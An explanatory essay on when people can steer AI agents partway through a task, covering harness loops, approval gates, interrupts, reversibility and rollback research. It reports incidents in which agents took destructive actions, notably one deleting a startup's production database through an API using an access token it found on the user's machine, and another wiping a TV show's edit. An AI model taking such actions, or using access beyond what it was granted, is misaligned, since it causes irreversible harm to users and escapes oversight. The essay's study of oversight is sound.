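# Which kinds of work let people steer AI agents partway through a task

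## What does it mean to steer an agent partway through a task?

An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a task by using tools to take actions such as running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. It may work for minutes, hours or days on a single request, making many small decisions that the request left open. Steering means changing what the agent does during that time without restarting the task. People can do this easily in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others, partly because of how agents run.

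### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. A program around it, which developers call the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model reasons about what to do and outputs a "tool call", which specifies an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

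Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which someone asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool call. Bigger jobs chain dozens of calls in the same way.

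A step is one action and its result, and a trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results on one task. Companies tend to talk of "turns" instead, which is confusing because GitHub's *The agent loop* uses the word for a single call to the model, while GitHub's *Steering and queueing* uses it for everything the agent does in answer to one message. The model receives the full record on every call and nothing new between calls, so a person who wants to change its course has to add something to that record or act on the harness.

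### Ways into a run

Suppose an office manager, Dana, asks an agent to book a dinner for her team of twelve next Thursday. The agent can search the web, read and edit the team's files, pay through a booking site and send email. A checkpoint is any point where Dana can inspect the work and redirect the agent before it continues.

The earliest chance to steer comes before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it explores and proposes a plan but edits no source files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Dana's agent similarly returns with three restaurants and proposes to reserve at the first. She rules that one out with a single sentence, because it has stairs and one of her colleagues uses a wheelchair.

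Next the agent tries to pay a deposit. Dana has set up an approval gate here, a checkpoint that the agent cannot pass until a person approves. The harness receives the tool call and holds it. LangChain's software, which developers use to build agents, saves the state of the run and waits indefinitely for an answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also pauses for approvals. If Dana refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. She can also attach a reason, such as "use the company card". GitHub lists giving a reason for a refusal among the uses of steering.

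Settings largely determine how many gates a run has. In manual mode, Claude Code requires approval before every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without prompting the user. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

While the agent compares menus, Dana remembers that two people are vegetarian. She types this and presses Enter. The agent keeps working and reads the message between steps.

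A little later she notices that it is preparing to invite the entire company, so she interrupts it by pressing stop. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the running tool call and the agent waits for a new instruction. Developers who run agents on Anthropic's servers can send an interrupt followed immediately by a new instruction. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the interrupt immediately stops a response that the model is still writing, but running tool calls can delay the interrupt.

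The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Suppose it finds that two of the twelve are away on Thursday, and asks Dana whether she prefers Thursday with ten people or Wednesday with everybody. Whether Dana gets that question depends partly on how the product is designed. *Agent Intervention*, which documents testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a tool that lets an agent put such questions to a person. With the institute's recommended setup, the run waits if nobody has connected to answer. GitHub's autopilot mode is instead meant for unattended work. If the model stops without marking the task complete, the harness inserts a message telling it to continue and settle open questions itself.

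Finally, Dana discovers that the agent has overwritten the team's list of dietary needs, so she goes back to a saved state, a copy of the work from earlier in the run. Claude Code saves one at every prompt, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files undoes the damage, but the conversation still includes what the agent did. If she restores only the conversation, she can remove a bad idea from it, but the files stay as they are. Neither option can undo a payment or a sent email, because Claude Code cannot save the state of remote systems.

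### What happens to a message sent mid-run

When Dana sends her note about the vegetarians, the model is either writing or waiting for a tool to finish. It can't take in the note during either, so the harness puts it in a queue. GitHub's Copilot checks its queue just before each new call to the model and adds what it finds to the record as a new message from the user. In Claude Code, the waiting message stays visible, and according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the user can take it back and edit it until the harness delivers it.

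The UK AI Security Institute publishes code for a minimal agent that runs in a loop. Each pass collects any messages from the operator, then calls the model, then runs the tools. An ordinary message can therefore enter only at the start of a pass.

This is why Dana's note cannot change an action already under way. Once the booking site is processing an order for twelve set menus, the model has already written the full request, and the program carrying it out does not read the conversation. The note reaches the model after the order has gone through, when the most the model can do is try to amend it.

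Steering is more complicated when the model requests several actions at once, such as reserving a table, paying the deposit and emailing the team. OpenClaw is an agent that people can message through chat apps, and its documentation, *Steering queue*, gives unusually exact rules for this case. If the calls run one after another, the harness lets the current call finish and skips those that have not started. The model receives a placeholder result for each skipped call, showing that it did not run, and then reads the new message. If the calls launch together, the harness skips none of them. OpenClaw doesn't check for messages before launching the first call, even when the calls run one after another, so a correction can arrive before that call begins and still fail to stop it.

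The delay before the model reads a message is roughly as long as the running tool calls take. This hardly matters for a calendar lookup, but a long computation might take hours. Some products offer a way around the wait. Claude Code has a key that moves a running command into the background, so the model can read the message right away while the command continues. OpenClaw has a "Send now" link that interrupts the running tool, if the tool can stop safely, without ending the rest of the run.

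Typing "stop" is different from pressing stop, because a typed message waits in the queue like any other. According to OpenClaw, a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that anything has stopped, and the model may not have read a message yet when the screen shows it as sent. OpenClaw sends real stop commands through a separate path.

Products also differ in how they treat a message sent mid-run. In Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, written for users of an app-building agent, the default is to feed the message into the work in progress. GitHub's kit for developers holds it until the agent has finished, unless the developer chooses otherwise. The same message can thus be a correction in one product and a follow-up request in another. If a correction comes too late, GitHub's kit moves it to the front of the queue for the next round of work, while in OpenAI's *Codex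 App Server* the request to steer fails if nothing is running. Some agents have no way to take in messages during their loop, so the institute's software lets an operator watch and cancel them but not redirect them.

Once the message is in the record, it is one piece of text among many. GitHub advises keeping corrections short and warns that several in quick succession can degrade the work. For a big change of direction, it suggests considering a fresh start. On long runs, the record can outgrow what the model can read at once. Claude Code then compresses it into a summary, which may leave out detailed early instructions, so a correction that the agent followed at step 10 could be gone by step 200.

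### Two reasons to steer

When Dana sent the note about the vegetarians, she was updating what she wanted, and the agent had done nothing wrong. When she interrupted over the company-wide invitation, she was catching a mistake. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* gives the same two reasons for redirecting an agent: it is heading the wrong way, or the user realises that the original prompt needs adjusting.

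Updating a request requires much less of a person than catching a mistake. To update a request, Dana only has to know what she wants and have a way to tell the agent. She doesn't need to follow its work. To catch a mistake, she has to look at the work and understand it well enough to spot the error in time. Someone who knows no mathematics can tell a theorem-proving agent to switch problems, but it takes a mathematician to find the false step in its argument. Work that is hard to read therefore mainly makes it harder to catch mistakes, and affects people's ability to update their requests much less.

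*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some evidence of how often people interrupt an agent to correct mistakes and how often they do so because they have changed their minds. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in only 5% the person was changing the requirements partway through. The 32% can't all be counted as catching mistakes, because missing context is often something the person knew all along and had not thought to mention, which falls somewhere between correcting a mistake and changing one's mind. The count also covers only one coding product and may miss people who changed their minds and typed a message without interrupting. It still suggests that plain changes of mind account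 for few of the interruptions in coding.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and another 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. These questions help the agent find out what the person wants, but they do much less to catch mistakes, because an agent that doesn't notice it has gone wrong won't stop to ask.

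Engineers have long studied both how people supervise machines and when machines should ask people what they want. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control from the 1960s on, partly through work on remote manipulators whose signals arrived too late for direct control by hand. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and occasionally steps in, while a computer handles the rapid sensing and acting. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human stops it in time. These levels nearly match an approval gate and an interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, addresses how a machine should act when it is uncertain what its user wants. "Mixed initiative"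 means that either side may take the lead. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected value of acting was *p* times the value of acting if the user did want it, plus (1 − *p*) times the value, usually negative, of acting if not. LookOut calculated the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, then chose the option with the highest expected value. It left the user alone when *p* was low, acted when *p* was high and asked in between.

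### Steering and reviewing

Steering differs from reviewing finished work, even if the same person does both. A reviewer can test the complete result, then accept it, reject it or send it back. Someone who steers sees only partial work, and the agent may have moved on by the time the message arrives. But a correction midway can save wasted effort, and can sometimes prevent an effect that can't be undone by rejecting the work later. An approval gate has elements of both, because a person reviews a single action before the agent takes it.

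In software, the difference between steering an agent and reviewing its work afterwards can seem unimportant. A programmer can let Copilot work undisturbed, read the changes when it finishes and discard them all, losing little besides time and computing costs. But if Dana waits until Thursday morning to review her dinner booking, the deposit will already be paid and the whole company invited.

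## Which features of a task give people a chance to intervene?

Dana could correct some parts of her dinner booking but not others. She needed only one sentence to rule out the restaurant with stairs, because the agent had named it in plain English and had not yet reserved anything. Her note about the vegetarians came too late to stop the order for twelve set menus. The agent and the controls were the same both times, so the difference came from the work. People's chance to intervene depends largely on five features of a task: readable intermediate work, early error signals, pause tolerance, reversibility and existing handoffs.

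### Five features

Intermediate work is readable if a competent person can quickly understand the partial results. An agent rewriting a company's travel policy produces a draft in ordinary English, and a manager can see within minutes that the hotel allowance is wrong. An agent training an image classifier produces a file of several million numbers that nobody can read. An engineer can plot how often the classifier makes mistakes, but the plot shows only that something is wrong, and the engineer has to know what is wrong to redirect the agent. Quantity also matters, because an overseer may miss the important line in a 300-page log. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that the right information has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

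Early error signals are evidence, before a run ends, that it is going wrong. If an agent moving ten thousand addresses into a new database swaps the postcode and the city, the database can reject the first record. An agent planning a farm's planting gets no such rejection. A bad plan can look as sensible as a good one, so the farmer can read and understand it in April and still not discover the mistake until September. Gaube and colleagues add that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do.

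Work has pause tolerance if both the work and its surroundings can wait for a person without loss. An agent translating a novel can stop on Friday and resume on Monday, losing only the weekend. The harness can also pause an agent bidding in an online auction indefinitely, but the auction will close whether or not anyone has answered the agent's question.

Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects of past actions, and how much effort or money that takes. If an agent gives 2,000 photos the wrong names, a script can restore the old ones in seconds. If it emails the photos to the wrong client, the sender can apologise and ask the client to delete them, but can't get them back. Pausing the agent at that point wouldn't help, because the client already has the photos. Many actions fall in between, such as booking a ticket that the airline will refund for a fee. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai,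 Li and Wang, 2026) builds a formal theory on these differences.

Existing handoffs are points where work already passed from one person to another before agents did it. In many companies, one employee enters a supplier's invoice and another approves the payment. If an agent takes over the data entry, the approver is still there, knows what a suspicious invoice looks like and has the authority to refuse it. Other work may have had no handoffs, as when a single analyst cleaned a dataset, chose a statistical model and wrote up the conclusions without showing anyone the work in between. If an agent takes over that job, somebody has to create a checkpoint and find someone to staff it. But a handoff doesn't guarantee that anyone feels responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two officially designated overseers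 was responsible for what.

### When one feature is missing

If a task lacks one of these features, the others can be useless. Suppose an agent prepares a newsletter for 80,000 customers. The text is readable, the mailing can wait until tomorrow, and an editor has approved every issue for years. But the agent has copied a price from an outdated list. Nothing in the draft looks odd, so the editor approves it, and the company learns of the mistake only when a customer complains. Even if the company could recall the emails, it would be repairing the damage after the run rather than steering the agent. The editor might well have caught a misspelt headline in the same draft, so the features depend on the kind of error as well as on the task.

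According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". The effects of these conditions multiply more than they add, so a reviewer with a 90% chance of getting the evidence in time and a 90% chance of understanding it still has no chance of intervening usefully if they can't change the result.

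A reviewer in that position may still get the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent.

Some missing features are easier to make up for than others. A company can add a handoff where none existed, and pausing matters less if people can easily undo what the agent does in the meantime. A lack of early error signals is much harder to make up for, at least when the aim is to catch mistakes. People who want to step in because they have changed their minds don't need those signals.

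### Enough time before the commitment point

A commitment point is the step after which people can no longer cheaply undo an action's effect, such as the payment of a non-refundable deposit. To prevent that effect, a person has to finish intervening first:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to the next commitment point

Both sides are measured from the first sign of trouble. If no sign appears before the commitment point, a person can prevent the mistake only by luck.

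Nuclear engineers use almost the same sum for fires. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1852* (2007) is a guide to judging whether a plant's staff can respond to a fire by operating equipment by hand. Its timeline starts with the first indication of a fire, which may already have been growing undetected. Operators then need time to confirm and locate the fire, and time to act, which includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment and checking that the action has worked. All of this, plus a safety margin, has to fit into the time available to bring the plant to a safe shutdown.

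The margin exists because the guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. In one example, a crew needs less than 15 minutes in a demonstration, and the plant would still avoid damage if the crew took 30. The guide doesn't require doubling the time in every case, but it tells analysts to assume that equipment fails when operators have the least time left.

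The same arithmetic works for an agent. Suppose an agent tidying a customer database draws up a list of accounts to delete that wrongly includes active customers, and the deletion will start in four minutes. A supervisor checks the log every two minutes, so in the worst case it takes 120 seconds to notice the list and another 90 to see what is wrong with it. A typed correction then waits 60 seconds for a running tool to finish, which brings the total to 270 seconds, 30 seconds too long. If the supervisor presses stop instead and the harness cancels the tool within five seconds, the total is 215 seconds, and the accounts survive with only 25 seconds to spare.

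An approval gate does much more to help the supervisor intervene. The harness pauses the deletion while the supervisor reads the list, and the request for approval draws their attention to it, but they still have to understand it.

Without a gate, people may have almost no time to intervene. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a US startup that makes software for rental businesses. According to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent sent a single call to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The sequence reportedly took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Even someone watching the screen would have had only seconds to read the command, realise what it would do and press stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns more generally that emergency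 kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

### When a checkpoint is worth having

Even with enough time, a checkpoint can cost more than it saves. The reviewer's time costs money, the agent sits idle, and the reviewer may wrongly send a good run off course. A simple test weighs these against the benefit. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A checkpoint is worth having if

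p·d·S − (1−p)·f·H > c

where:

- p is the chance that the run is off course
- d is the chance that the reviewer sees it, if so
- S is the loss that the correction avoids
- f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly diverts a good run
- H is the harm of doing that
- c is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose p = 0.2, d = 0.6, S = $500, f = 0.05, H = $200 and c = $30. On average, the reviewer saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 500 = $60 by catching bad runs and loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 200 = $8 by spoiling good ones. The net benefit of $52 exceeds the $30 cost, so the checkpoint is worthwhile.

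If the reviewer can barely follow the work and catches only one bad run in ten (d = 0.1), the saving drops to $10. Subtracting the $8 still lost to spoiled runs leaves $2, far less than the $30 it has to cover. With the other numbers fixed, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of bad runs for the checkpoint to pay for itself. A reviewer who catches one in ten is still worth having if each catch saves more than $1,900.

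A checkpoint can also stop being worthwhile because the agent improves. With the original reviewer, if only one run in twenty goes off course, the net benefit is $5.50. This fits *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which holds that people cannot approve every action in long chains. It recommends setting intervention points according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. By the test, the remaining gates should be at the steps where S is largest.

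The five features affect different parts of the sum. Readable work raises d and usually lowers f and c. Early error signals allow an earlier checkpoint, when a correction can still save most of the work. Delay costs less when the work tolerates pauses, and where a handoff already exists, the company is often already paying for the reviewer.

People have more chances to intervene when work is reversible, because they can still correct a mistake after the agent makes it. They also have less reason to stop the agent for approval before each action. If a company can undo a mistake for $40, an approval step that prevents it saves about $40, provided that someone would have noticed the mistake before it did other damage.

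The test treats d as fixed, although reviewers who face many checkpoints get tired, and it assumes that the agent makes good use of a correction. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for automated critics, which are models that watch an agent and step in when they predict failure. This version counts only successes and failures, leaving out the effort of review. If stepping in rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed and spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25% of the time. In the paper's experiments, even a critic that predicted failures accurately sometimes lowered the agent's success rate.

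### Perrow's tight and loose coupling

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, long before there were AI agents, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied which processes can wait. His influential answer, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), distinguished tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, processing can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system allows delays, changes of order and alternative methods. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started. Among health care organisations, the site classes only hospitals as tightly coupled.

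Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contrasts a dam with a university. When part of a dam fails, nobody can isolate the failure, and other parts fail too. A university is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and retract or delay a mistaken decision. Loose coupling therefore covers most of pause tolerance and some of reversibility.

Perrow's other dimension is complexity, or how far parts of a system can interact unexpectedly. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem in one can show up in the other. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow considered systems that are both complex and tightly coupled the most prone to accidents that no one can foresee. The timing condition helps explain why, since people need longer to understand a problem in a complex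 system and tight coupling leaves them less time to do it. At Three Mile Island, the operators received correct but misleading indications, acted as they had been trained to and made things worse. Over half of the core melted, and Perrow credits a newcomer's insight, about two hours into the accident, with saving the rest.

Critics mainly object that these concepts are too vague. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that they are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers, and that it applies to only a very small category of them. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes the related criticism that the theory has no criteria for quantifying complexity. This vagueness is a problem when applying the theory to agents. One observer could call a coding run loosely coupled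 because the edits can wait, and another could call it tightly coupled because the agent is repairing a website that customers are using. It seems more useful to ask how long each step can wait than to classify the whole run.

### Do the features belong to the domain or to the tools?

On one view, the chance to intervene depends on the task's domain. A chemical reaction runs at its own speed, a difficult proof is hard to read however it is formatted, and an email is out of the sender's control once it has arrived. Zhai and colleagues take this view of the costs of undoing an action, which they call "properties of the action space, not of the algorithm". A more capable agent can't avoid those costs once it has acted. But they also say that people can reduce the costs by changing the tools, for instance by making actions reversible by default.

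The other view starts from that concession and holds that the features belong largely to the tools and habits people have built around the work. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also loosen the coupling itself. Airliners can't stop in mid-air, but air traffic control gives people time to correct mistakes. It divides the airspace into sectors, strictly controls handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to fix an error before it becomes dangerous. Perrow agrees in his entry that separation rules somewhat loosened the coupling of air traffic control.

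The PocketOS deletion illustrates this view particularly clearly. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a storage volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately with no way to undo it. The agent used the API, with an access token it had found on the user's machine. Railway afterwards gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, which moved the commitment point by two days without changing the action or the data.

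According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway also recovered the lost data, although its first messages had suggested that it could not. A deletion may therefore turn out to be reversible even when nobody could have counted on it. Other victims have reportedly been less lucky. An agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

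Tools can also reduce how much work a pause holds up. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that when an action is waiting for approval, the software should hold only the steps that depend on its result and let the rest continue. Dana's agent could keep collecting dietary needs until she approved the deposit.

The tools view seems mostly right about reversibility, pause tolerance and handoffs in digital work, where a company can add a delay, a saved copy or an approver if it accepts the drawbacks, which can be considerable. Perrow notes that tight coupling often makes a process faster and more economical, and *Regulating AI Agents* observes that close oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. The domain matters more for physical processes, and for how soon errors show and how long a person needs to understand them. Even a well-designed undo window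 can close before anyone notices an error. People notice a missing production database quickly, but 48 hours can easily pass before anyone looks for a rarely used archive.

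## How does the ability to undo actions limit late corrections?

A correction at step 2 of a run mostly changes what the agent will do next, but one at step 20 may also contradict what the agent has already done. Someone then has to undo that, make up for it or live with it. Zhai and colleagues built their theory around such late corrections. Their main claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". For example, after an agent sends an email, some outcomes the user could have had are no longer possible.

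Products such as Claude Code accept messages mid-run, although current agents have been described as leaving the user only two options: wait for a result that may be wrong, or interrupt and lose all progress. Accepting a message still leaves open what should happen to the work already done.

### What the agent believes and what it has changed

The theory divides an agent's state into epistemic state and world state. The epistemic state is what the agent believes and has found out, all of which is in the record that the harness sends to the model. The world state is what the agent has changed outside that record, such as files, bookings and other people's inboxes. The harness can always restore the epistemic state but can only partly restore the world state, as with Claude Code's saved states.

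Mistaking a restored record for an undone action can make things worse. If the harness only restores the agent's record to a point before it booked a hotel, the booking still stands, but the agent has no record of it and may well book a second room.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

| Class | Definition | Example | If a correction conflicts with it |
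|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the world | Searching for flights | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file | A small cost to undo it |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | A cost that no algorithm can avoid |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it at a bearable cost | A settled payment | The agent can't fully meet the corrected request |

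"Read-only" would be a closer term for what the theory requires than "idempotent", which in computing usually describes an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or many times. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the room's temperature.

The last column is the paper's central proposition, which follows directly from the definitions, since a compensable action is by definition one that takes effort or expense to put right. The proposition is therefore only as useful as the classes, and these are harder to apply than they look. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a system for controlling when agents' actions take effect, call it irreversible. So do Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, if the agent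 meant the message for outsiders, even when the sender can delete it afterwards. Either label can be right, depending on what the email contains. A second email can correct a wrong dinner time, but it can't undo the leak of a list of salaries.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real agent tools on their five-level scale, rating 62.1% as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI help. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Since someone who helped create the scale disagreed with the draft this often, a company labelling its tools should expect many arguable cases.

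### The reversibility ratio and the adaptation cost

The reversibility ratio, ρ, is meant to show before a run starts how hard the task will be to correct:

ρ = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for the task

If three of an agent's eight tools make bookings, make payments or send email, ρ is 5/8, or 0.625. At ρ = 1, the agent can cleanly undo anything it does.

Once a correction arrives, the adaptation cost is what it takes to absorb it:

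adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

Compensation includes things like cancellation fees. Abandoned work is the effort spent on steps the agent discards. Adding the two requires a common unit, which the theory doesn't specify.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Suppose Dana asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for her colleague Omar. It has taken eight steps:

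1. Search for flights (idempotent)
2. Check the visa rules (idempotent)
3. Write a draft itinerary with arrival on Tuesday (reversible)
4. Book a flight for Tuesday, with a $60 cancellation fee (compensable)
5. Search for hotels (idempotent)
6. Book a hotel in the old town, with a $40 cancellation fee (compensable)
7. Create an expense sheet (reversible)
8. Look up restaurants near the hotel (idempotent)

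Now Dana writes that Omar needs to stay within walking distance of the conference centre. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback, under which the software scans the run from the beginning for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the updated request. A language model makes these judgements. The flight in step 4 is still fine, but the hotel in step 6 is too far away, so the software undoes everything from step 6 on by cancelling the hotel and deleting the expense sheet. It then cuts the record back to the end of step 5, and the agent plans again from there with the correction included. The hotel search is still in the record, so the agent can pick another hotel straight away.

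If each discarded step is worth $2, this costs $46, with $40 for the hotel and $6 for three steps. A full restart would also cancel the flight and discard all eight steps. That would cost $116, and the agent would then have to buy the flight again.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule picks the rollback point that minimizes compensation and waste. The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can make earlier work incompatible with the new request, and that rolling back further never reduces compensation or waste. Rolling back to a point later than step 5 would leave the wrong hotel in place, and rolling back to an earlier point would discard more work than necessary.

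But the theorem only compares places to cut, and everything after the cut must be undone. Suppose instead that Dana had written that Omar must arrive on Monday. The earliest conflict would be the flight in step 4, and the rule would cancel the hotel too, although that booking needs only an extra night. Because the scan skips reversible actions, the rule would also leave the draft itinerary listing Tuesday. The agent would have to notice that while replanning.

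*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) replaces the single cut with a separate decision to keep, patch or discard each earlier result. On the CostBench benchmark, results that were still valid after a typical revision accounted for 43% of the cost of a restart. However, a frontier model was unreliable when it had to make these decisions one result at a time. Deciding on each result separately can save more work, but it also gives the model more chances to keep something it should have discarded.

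### Sagas in database theory

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A long transaction can lock parts of the database until it finishes, which keeps shorter ones waiting. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, so that other work can run in between. If the sequence stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the changes already made. Omar's trip fits this pattern well because each main step has a booking and a matching cancellation.

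Sagas handle failures, where the goal stays the same and the system undoes the whole job. When Dana corrects the agent, however, she changes the goal, and much of the earlier work may still serve the new one.

Other work runs between a transaction and its compensation, so other people may already have used the intermediate results. Compensation therefore can't simply restore the earlier state. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation undoes a transaction's effects based on their meaning and leaves later transactions that relied on them intact. The result may differ from what would have happened if the original transaction had never run.

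Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file and another person then edits it too. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in every test. Merging the versions kept the other person's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merging procedure left the file as it was. The adaptation cost, at least when measured in the agent's own steps, doesn't capture how a mistake gets harder to undo as colleagues build on it, even while the agent is idle.

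### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested the rollback rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office jobs: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps, and the first compensable action comes at step 9. The correction arrived immediately after that action and contradicted it. In one case, the agent had just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue.

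The main experiment consisted of 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, or 144 for each of seven ways of responding. A second copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5, checking the agent's account against the emails, bookings and payments it had made. The main results, averaged per run, were:

| Response to the correction | Quality | Discarded steps | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
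| None needed: agent knew everything at the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Add the correction to the record, no rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The experiment could not distinguish rollback from restart in quality, and both fell well short of the agent that had the right request from the beginning. Zhai and colleagues stress that rollback discarded 14.6 times fewer steps, but it saved less than a tenth of the total steps. It also used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), including those for scoring and conflict checks. With real tools, the reduction in undo calls would probably matter more, because each call could carry a fee. Rollback made 0.78 undo calls per run, compared with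 3.44 for a restart.

The factor of 14.6 also depends a lot on timing. Because the correction came right after the action it contradicted, rollback rarely had to discard more than one step. In a separate simulation, the researchers varied the timing, using a deterministic stand-in for the model. When the correction came just after the first costly action, rollback discarded 0.49 steps and a restart discarded 5.33. When it came after all the costly actions, the figures were 2.10 and 7.67, so rollback's advantage shrank from about elevenfold to less than fourfold. By then, every method scored about the same on quality, between 2.89 and 3.11. This fits the claim that no algorithm removes the limit on late corrections, although a stand-in can't show how well a real model would cope.

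Rollback didn't always help. When the correction only added a requirement, such as inviting the marketing team as well, the score was 3.60 with rollback and 3.63 without it. The earlier invitations were still valid, and the agent only had to send more. When the correction imposed a restriction, such as a budget limit, the score was 2.72 with rollback and 1.92 without it. It seems sensible to roll back only when the correction makes earlier work wrong.

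The agent also has to do something useful after the rollback. In a smaller test of Claude Haiku 4.5, with 60 runs per method, rollback scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the correction (2.08). Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are both well behind the best models of late 2026, which may replan better.

### Does the ratio predict how hard a task is to correct?

Zhai and colleagues use the ratio ρ to derive a bound: a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)·*n* actions with unavoidable costs, on average. But ρ is based on which tools an agent has, not how often it calls them. For example, an agent with three search tools and one payment tool has ρ = 0.75. The bound for 40 steps is then at least ten costly actions, even if the agent has searched 39 times and paid once. The bound therefore requires a further assumption, for instance that the agent uses all its tools about equally often.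 It also requires that the correction conflict with every costly action, since a payment that still suits the new request doesn't have to be undone.

The first assumption fails in StreamBench's own barbecue example. There, ρ was 0.25 and the correction came after nine steps, so the bound predicts at least 6.75 costly actions, but the run contained only one.

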